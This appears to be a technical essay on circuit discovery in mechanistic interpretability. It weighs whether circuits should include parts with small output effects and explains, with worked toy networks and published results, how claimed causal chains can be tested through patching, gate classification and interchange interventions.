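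## Should a circuit include parts that barely affect the output?

If researchers require every part of a circuit to change the output, they leave out parts that help build the model's intermediate representations, such as A in the linear example. But if they keep every part that affects some later part, the graph quickly grows too large to read. Suppose each feature depends noticeably on 20 features in the layer before it. Tracing one layer-3 feature back through layers 2, 1 and 0 adds 20, 400 and 8,000 features, minus any overlap.

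Mueller describes this as a trade-off between recall, the share of the relevant parts that the circuit contains, and precision, the share of the circuit's parts that are relevant. His main evidence that output-based methods miss something important comes from one feature in Pythia-70M.

### A feature with no incoming edges

Marks and colleagues found a circuit for continuing numbered lists, such as predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They found the behaviour automatically, by clustering passages in which the model confidently predicted the next token. They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the log-probability of the correct token.

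The circuit combined two mechanisms. *Induction* features detect a repeated pattern, such as "Step" followed by a number, and copy what followed it earlier. *Succession* features promote the next item in a sequence. The circuit had early features that detect particular number tokens, but one succession feature, in the layer 3 attention, had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show how the model gets from single numbers to sequences.

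Mueller ran the same method on the same passages, this time targeting the activation of that succession feature instead of the log-probability. The method could now keep any earlier feature that raised that activation, whatever its effect on the predicted token. He labelled the resulting features by hand, looking at which text activated each one and which logits changed most without it.

The new circuit contains a chain of increasingly specific detectors. Features in layer 0 respond to particular numbers, those in layer 1 to sequences of numbers in any order, and those in layer 2 to increasing sequences. A second chain starts with features that respond to every comma. These lead to features that respond only to commas in lists of numbers, and then to features that respond to both the commas and the entries of such lists. Mueller concludes that the target feature does detect succession, but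 mainly for numbers.

The experiment does not support the second half of that conclusion. The passages were numbered lists. A detector for letter sequences would probably be inactive on them, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Marks and colleagues describe the layer 3 succession features as general, because they continue sequences of letters as well as numbers.

This evidence also comes from a single feature in a very small model, and the labels depend on one researcher's judgement. Some of the recovered features respond to citations such as "[@12]", which are common in these passages. Mueller acknowledges that these features may reflect this particular text more than how the model continues lists.

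He did not test whether removing the recovered detectors changes the predicted number, so the case does not show that any chain is non-transitive. A threshold alone could produce the same gap. Suppose the succession feature has an activation of 5, and removing it lowers the log-probability of the correct number by 1. Five detectors each contribute 1 to that activation and affect the output only through the feature. Removing one detector then lowers the log-probability by 0.2, if the effect is proportional to the activation.

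Both circuits used a node threshold of 0.4, but one applied it to activation and the other to log-probability. Each detector passes the activation threshold but fails the log-probability threshold, which the succession feature passes easily. The output-based circuit would therefore show the succession feature without any inputs, even though removing all five detectors would eliminate its effect. The method misses the detectors in this example because it tests them one at a time, not because one route offsets another.

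### Predicting behaviour and editing it

Mueller argues for including such parts mainly because they help researchers predict how a model will generalise. The succession feature should help the model continue a list of weekdays if it responds to any ordered sequence, but not if it responds only to increasing numbers. When the prompt is a numbered list, its effect on the output could be the same either way, so a researcher would have to look at what activates it to tell which is true. He compares leaving out these earlier parts to saying that the hiker ducked and survived without mentioning the boulder.

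Researchers who want to edit a model may not need this history. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Their circuit for the version built on Pythia-70M had 67 features. They set 55 of these to zero because they judged them irrelevant to profession. The 55 included features that respond to female names and pronouns.

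On biographies balanced by gender, the classifier's accuracy at identifying professions rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Its answers matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, down from 87.4% and close to chance. In Gemma-2-2B, a similar edit raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%. Retraining the final classification step then raised it to 95.0%. Marks and colleagues had selected the features by their effect on the output, and didn't need to know how the model computed them.

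This result also weakens the argument from generalisation. An output-based circuit was enough to identify why the classifier would fail on new biographies, because researchers could tell what each feature responded to from the text that activated it. They could examine a succession feature the same way, with lists of letters and weekdays. The feature's earlier inputs are most useful when those examples are ambiguous, or when researchers want to know how the model computes the feature.

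The case for leaving parts out is simpler when the only goal of pruning is to run the task with fewer parts. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports smaller circuits that still perform the task, and finds many irrelevant neurons inside components that coarser methods had marked as important. Someone with that goal has no reason to keep those neurons.

Mueller accepts that output-based circuits may be enough for editing and pruning. But he cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that the components with the largest measured effects are not the best places to edit a model, and asks whether missed causes partly explain this. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues also say that the standard of success depends on the goal. A circuit meant as an explanation has to be understandable to people, which matters less for one meant to guide an edit. That is a reason to include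 the parts that make a feature intelligible, but also a reason to keep the graph short.

### Is some lost recall acceptable?

The version of Pythia-70M that Mueller studied has nearly 600,000 sparse features, so any practical method will miss some relevant ones. Mueller argues that this matters even if the circuit captures most of the behaviour, because the omissions are systematic. If a model encodes some kinds of information more redundantly than others, tests of single parts will miss those kinds more often, and researchers will get a biased picture of what the model does.

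Other studies support his point about redundancy. In the IOI circuit, backup heads hide some of the name movers' importance. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) finds that a measure that accounts for interactions ranks the name movers above their backups. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) tested features from *cross-layer transcoders*, interpretable networks that stand in for a model's MLPs. Most features had no effect when removed one at a time. On average, only about 185 in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B did, so the method had to rank the rest at random.

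Mueller's argument is less complete for parts that mostly affect other internal parts. He says researchers must capture these too, but the reason he gives for expecting a bias is redundancy. The example with five detectors suggests another reason. If many early features each contribute a little to one later feature, an output threshold will remove the early features and keep the later one. Most of the missing parts would then come from early processing.

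Denoising missed most of the early heads in the IOI circuit, but noising found them, so the bias depends on the method as well as the model.

Parts that each have little effect on the output can also have a large effect together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* divides the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into small components and identifies which are important for each input. The researchers then searched for the most damaging way to fully or partly remove only the *unimportant* components. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They still defend leaving out barely involved parts, because such damaging combinations are extremely rare and the shorter description predicts nearly all the cases people care about.

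That defence is reasonable for prediction under ordinary conditions, but weaker for editing the model, since an edit may remove an unusual combination of parts.

### Diverse data, held-out tests and short descriptions

Mueller proposes keeping some local effects and using more diverse data to filter out the unhelpful ones. Suppose a citation feature has an effect of 1 on passages with citations and no effect on others. If half the passages contain citations, its average effect is 0.5 and it passes a threshold of 0.4. If only 5% do, its average effect is 0.05 and the feature fails. But a feature that detects sequences of letters would fail for the same reason if only 5% of the lists used letters. Diverse data therefore removes features that affect few inputs, whether or not they would help explain the behaviour.

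His second proposal is to evaluate circuits on held-out data that differ from the original data in controlled ways. For the succession feature, researchers could use numbered lists without citations, then lists of letters. This would directly test the main argument for including the added parts, which is that they improve predictions on new inputs. The test is hardest to run on the word-specific features at the start of a circuit, which Marks and colleagues left out of their faithfulness test.

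The third proposal is to prefer parts that most shorten a description of the program behind the behaviour. Mueller expects the number-list feature to do this better than the citation feature, but gives no calculation. The usual formal measure is the length of an explanation plus the length of the corrections it still needs. Suppose describing each feature and its connections takes 15 bits. If the number-list feature removes 200 bits of corrections and the citation feature removes 10, only the number-list feature shortens the total and is worth including.

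The answer depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the description length of its behaviour on each input. If the behaviour is only the final output, this criterion may also leave out A and B, since their combined effect is small. If the description must also account for B's value, it must include A.

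*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that its method looks for a short description of the weights a model uses on an input, which is not the same as a short description of the computation. The paper also says that the field lacks a general measure of how simple a component's computation is. Counting nodes is not enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any model has a trivial circuit with one hidden variable that stands for the entire model. This circuit reproduces the output perfectly without explaining how the model computes it.

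Mueller rejects description length as a theory of causation, because a variable can help describe an effect without producing it. His criterion avoids this problem if researchers first use interventions to identify causes and then use description length to choose among them.

Attribution graphs offer a different compromise. *Circuit Tracing* builds them in a "replacement model", in which cross-layer transcoders replace the MLPs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a version of the method in which each edge measures a direct effect on the next node, with the attention patterns frozen. It then ranks nodes by total influence and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 80% of it. In the succession example, the succession feature has an influence of 1 and the five detectors have 0.2 each, for a total of 2. Reaching 80% requires the succession feature and three of the detectors, so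 the succession feature no longer appears in the circuit without inputs.

This does not solve the problem of offsetting routes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines a node's influence as its signed contribution to the output through the graph's paths, so A in the linear example would still score only 1. The graphs also remain large, since keeping 95% of the influence typically reduces them from 600 to 5,000 features down to 200 to 700.

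### Three things a circuit may claim

Whether leaving out a part is a mistake depends on what researchers use the circuit to claim. They may claim that the output depends on each part, that each part affects the next, or that a particular path carries an effect to the output. The earlier examples show how these claims differ for a chain from A through B to C.

| Example | Does C depend on A? | Do both links hold? | Does the path through B carry an effect? |
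|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear network | Yes, but the effect is only 1 | Yes | Yes, an effect of 6 |
| Boulder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dog bite (three-valued press) | No | Yes | No |

Researchers who claim only that the output depends on each part of their circuit can correctly leave out A in the linear network, provided that they state their threshold. But readers cannot conclude from the omission that A has no role. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a behaviour that survives an intervention may be overdetermined. Makou and colleagues also warn that presenting one of many equally good circuits as *the* explanation overstates the evidence.

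A circuit meant to show a chain of local effects should include A, even if A barely affects the output. Mueller advises reading arrows as local effects by default, except in circuits such as those of Marks and colleagues, whose edges represent effects on the output. The two readings are easy to confuse. For example, Mueller and colleagues describe ACDC as searching for components that affect the ones it has already found, although it tests every edge by measuring the change in the final output.

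The third claim requires evidence about the path as a whole. In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) select whole paths because they think that testing single edges overlooks chains. For each prompt, they prune GPT-2 small while keeping its top prediction the same. They then look for paths that often survive on prompts requiring a skill but not on altered versions of those prompts. This measures how often a path survives, not the size of its effect. Removing all the paths they found for copying repeated sequences reduced accuracy on that task from 100% to 0%, which shows that the paths matter together but doesn't show what each one contributes.

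Both Pythia circuits include the same succession feature, but the edges in Mueller's circuit represent effects on that feature's activation, while those in the original circuit represent effects on the predicted number. Joining the circuits would produce a chain from number detectors through the succession feature to the prediction, but neither experiment measured the effect of that whole chain. A researcher who draws them as one diagram should therefore mark where the measured outcome changes.

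## How can a claimed chain be tested?

Testing a chain from A through B to C as a whole takes only a few more runs than testing its two links. The following network is small enough to work through by hand:

- B = A + 1
- D = max(0, 2A − 1)
- C = 4B − 3D

A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose a researcher claims that A affects C through B but does not yet know that D matters.

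| Run | A | B | D | C | Drop in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean prompt | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | |
| 2. A corrupted, everything else free | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3. B set to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 8 |
| 4. B set to its value from run 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5. A corrupted, B kept at its clean value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | −3 |
| 6. B and D set to their values from run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

### What each run rules out

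Run 2 measures both the end-to-end effect, which is 1, and the first link, where B falls from 2 to 1. If B had stayed the same, the claim would be wrong for this contrast and the researcher could stop. If C had stayed the same, C would not depend on A under this contrast, but the path through B might still carry an effect that another route cancels.

Run 3 is a common way to test the second link. It lowers C by 8, but it does so by moving B by 2, whereas A moved B by only 1. Run 4 instead passes on the change in B that A produced, and C falls by 4, which rules out a mismatch of contrasts. In the dog-bite example, the value passed on would be a right-handed press, and the bomb would still explode.

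Run 4 also gives the path-specific effect through B. Because A keeps its clean value, every other route out of A carries the clean signal, and the researcher doesn't need to freeze anything. (If the claim is that B acts on C *directly*, the components between B and C have to be frozen too, as in path patching.)

The effect through B is 4 but the end-to-end effect is 1, so something offsets most of it. The researcher can measure this offset in Run 5 without knowing its cause. With B held at its clean value, corrupting A raises C by 3, which is an effect of −3. Here the two effects add up to the total, 4 − 3 = 1. In a nonlinear network they would usually leave a remainder, which is the interaction between the routes.

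The researcher can look for the source of the offset by patching the other components that changed in run 2. Here, D is the only one. In run 6, the researcher sets both B and D to their values from run 2, and C falls to 4, as it did when A was corrupted. B and D therefore account for all of A's effect, unless other routes cancel each other out.

All of these runs use one replacement value for A, and other values can give different answers:

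| A | B | D | C | Drop in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Halving A raises C, but removing A lowers it. A researcher who replaced A's value with 0.25 would find no end-to-end effect. The counterweights in trained models responded roughly in proportion to the size of the intervention, but a researcher can't assume that in advance.

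In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) recommend varying the strength of an intervention. They corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The set of components that counted as important changed with the noise strength.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Every run in the first table starts from the clean prompt. A chain can fail such a test because a second input is enough to keep B active. Chen and colleagues address this by classifying edges into AND, OR and ADDER gates.

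Their toy circuit contains one of each:

- B₁ = A₁ AND A₂
- B₂ = A₃ OR A₄
- C = B₁ + B₂

On the clean prompt the four inputs are 1, so C is 2. On the corrupted prompt they are 0, and so is C. Changing one signal at a time gives:

| Signal changed | Change in C when noised | Change in C when denoised | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ | −1 | 0 | AND |
| A₃ or A₄ | 0 | +1 | OR |
| B₁ or B₂ | −1 | +1 | ADDER |

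A researcher who tested the chain from A₃ through B₂ to C only by noising would find no effect of A₃ on B₂ or C, because A₄ keeps B₂ on. Denoising reveals both effects, and so does noising A₃ and A₄ together, which lowers C by 1. By contrast, the chain from A₁ through B₁ appears only under noising.

Chen and colleagues classify the edges of a real model by comparing a noising circuit with a denoising circuit, keeping about the same number of edges in both. If the noising circuit were much larger, it would contain many ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacked, and these would look like AND edges. Finding both circuits takes at most twice as much computation as finding one.

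They checked the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or both inputs of a gate. They measured the receiving node's effect on the output as a change in KL divergence:

| Gate | Both inputs intact | One input removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The definitions imply this, but the middle column confirms it only weakly, because Chen and colleagues had sorted the edges by much the same kind of test.

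The stronger result concerns completeness, which they measure by deleting the circuit and testing the rest of the model. Lower accuracy means the circuit was more complete. With 1,000-edge circuits found by EAP, accuracy on the IOI task was 39% after deleting the noising circuit, 29% after deleting the denoising circuit, and 26% after deleting the combined circuit. So most of the improvement came from switching to denoising. But denoising circuits performed the task worse on their own than noising circuits did. Combined circuits performed it about as well as noising circuits, or better with EAP.

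The gates also matched what researchers already knew about the IOI heads. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR, where a node is on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Removing either input when both are on changes the node, and so does restoring either one when both are off. Both edges would therefore be classified as ADDER edges. Only testing the two inputs together can distinguish XOR from ADDER, because removing both leaves an XOR node unchanged.

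### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt never mentions Texas, but the claimed chain runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer.

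*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested a claimed chain by suppressing the model's Texas features and activating California features. The model then answered "Sacramento", according to a review of the paper.

This swap tests the second link, from the state to the answer. The prompt still contains "Dallas", so any route from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses the state features was too weak to prevent the change. The result is also more informative than an arbitrary wrong answer, because damage to the model could produce many wrong answers but probably not the capital of California.

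The swap does not test the first link, from Dallas to Texas, because it overwrites the Texas features directly. A researcher could test that link by replacing the Dallas features with those for Oakland and checking whether the California features become active. The researcher could then pass on only the resulting change in the state features, to see whether it is enough to change the answer. The swap alone cannot show this, because it can activate the California features more strongly than any mention of Oakland would. Finally, the researcher could change the city while holding the Texas features in place. If the model still answered "Austin", there would be no sign of another route from the city to the answer.

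### Testing a whole graph at once

A researcher who has a hypothesis about the entire computation can write it as a small program and compare it with the network. The usual test is the *interchange intervention*, associated with Atticus Geiger and colleagues. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The researcher matches each variable in the program to a group of neurons and chooses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher then runs both the program and the network on the base, but sets one variable and its matching neurons to the values they had on the source. *Interchange intervention accuracy* measures how closely the network's output agrees with the program's.

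Suppose that after runs 1 and 4 the researcher proposes the program B = A + 1, C = 4B − 3, which leaves out D. It reproduces both of those runs exactly. But with two prompts there are four combinations of base and source:

| Base | Source of B | C in the program | C in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 5 | 5 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 1 | 4 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 5 | 8 |

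The program is right in only two of the four cases because it treats D's contribution as a constant, which is correct on the clean prompt but wrong on the corrupted one. Including D gives the right answer in all four.

Testing a single link shows only whether C changes, or by how much in one context. In an interchange test, the program must give the right value of C in every context tried, and the researcher can also swap several variables at once, so an offsetting route is much harder to overlook. The hypothesis must also be right about which arrows are missing, since swapping a variable that supposedly has no influence should leave the output unchanged.

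However, a perfect score covers only the neurons that the researcher matched to a variable. Méloux and colleagues point out that *causal abstraction*, the theory that inspired the test, requires an account of all the network's states, whereas the accuracy score does not. In networks of realistic size, researchers must also estimate the score from a sample of inputs.

### Several graphs can pass

Méloux and colleagues tested how far such criteria narrow the possible explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and tried two programs. One combines "A or B" with "not both", and the other combines "A but not B" with "B but not A". Both achieved perfect interchange accuracy, and there were 159 different ways to match their variables to the neurons.

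Starting from circuits gave a similar result. The network contained 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

The problem grew with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so a language model, which has to do many things, might be more constrained than these toy networks. But a larger network trained on realistic data, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

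Stricter tests can eliminate some candidates. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post, treats a whole subcircuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, then applies noising and denoising to each. In a toy model, patching the subcircuit itself gave perfect scores for several candidates. Patching the environment singled out one set of nodes, but versions of this subcircuit with different edges between the same nodes all had identical scores. Tests of this kind can therefore support a choice of nodes without determining the edges between them, which a claimed chain has to specify.

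Méloux and colleagues note that having several valid explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. It matters more to someone claiming that the model reaches its answer by one particular chain.

### Activations that no prompt produces

In run 4, A and B are both 1, which no prompt could produce because B equals A + 1 on every prompt. Any test that sends a new value along one route and the old value along another creates such a mixture, even if both values are ordinary.

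Some replacement values are unnatural by themselves. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warn that zeros and random noise can take a model far from its usual activations. They consider averages safer, although Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces the average either. Suppose a feature is always either 0 or 10, and a later neuron responds only to values between 4 and 6. Replacing the feature with its average of 5 would activate a neuron that never fires on real prompts, so the researcher would record a link that the model never uses.

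Passing on a value the model itself computed, as in run 4, avoids part of this problem. The researcher can also check whether later activations in the patched run stay within their range on ordinary prompts.

### Results that vary with the method and the sample

Miller and colleagues repeated the test in which the IOI circuit had scored 87%, with small changes to the procedure. Cutting the edges outside the circuit, instead of removing whole nodes, gave substantially higher scores. When they cut edges only at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the version of the test that best represents the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%.

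A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. They also found that the circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts. For a chain, it is safest to report the end-to-end and path-specific effects for each prompt, or at least their spread across prompts.

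Methods sometimes disagree because they test different things. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled model that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing this edge's signal with the one from another prompt has no effect, but replacing it with zeros removes information that the model needs. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

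The choice of prompts adds further variation. Méloux and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled the same set of prompts and searched for a circuit each time, using three models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges found in either, and the average was 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

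Part of this instability comes from the models. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. A researcher testing one chain can avoid EAP's extra noise by using actual patching, because the test needs few runs.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits of attention heads and MLP layers across six tasks and five models. When two scoring methods were applied to the same task, the circuits they found had an average overlap of only 0.23. One of those methods found circuits for different tasks that had an overlap of 0.56. With that method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A chain that passes every test on one task may therefore be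 part of a circuit that the model uses for many tasks. Running the same tests on an unrelated task would show whether it is.

### The number of possible tests

If C is the logit difference, the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small form about 11,300 possible chains from one component through a later one to C. Run 2 is needed once per component and run 4 once per chain, so a researcher could test every such chain on a given prompt pair with fewer than 12,000 runs. Longer chains are far more numerous because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

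Testing groups of components is harder. The same 156 components form about 10⁴⁷ different groups, too many to test them all for backups or offsetting effects, so researchers have to decide in advance which groups to test. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest grouping components by function, as Wang and colleagues did by hand for the IOI circuit, and ask whether software could learn to find such groups.
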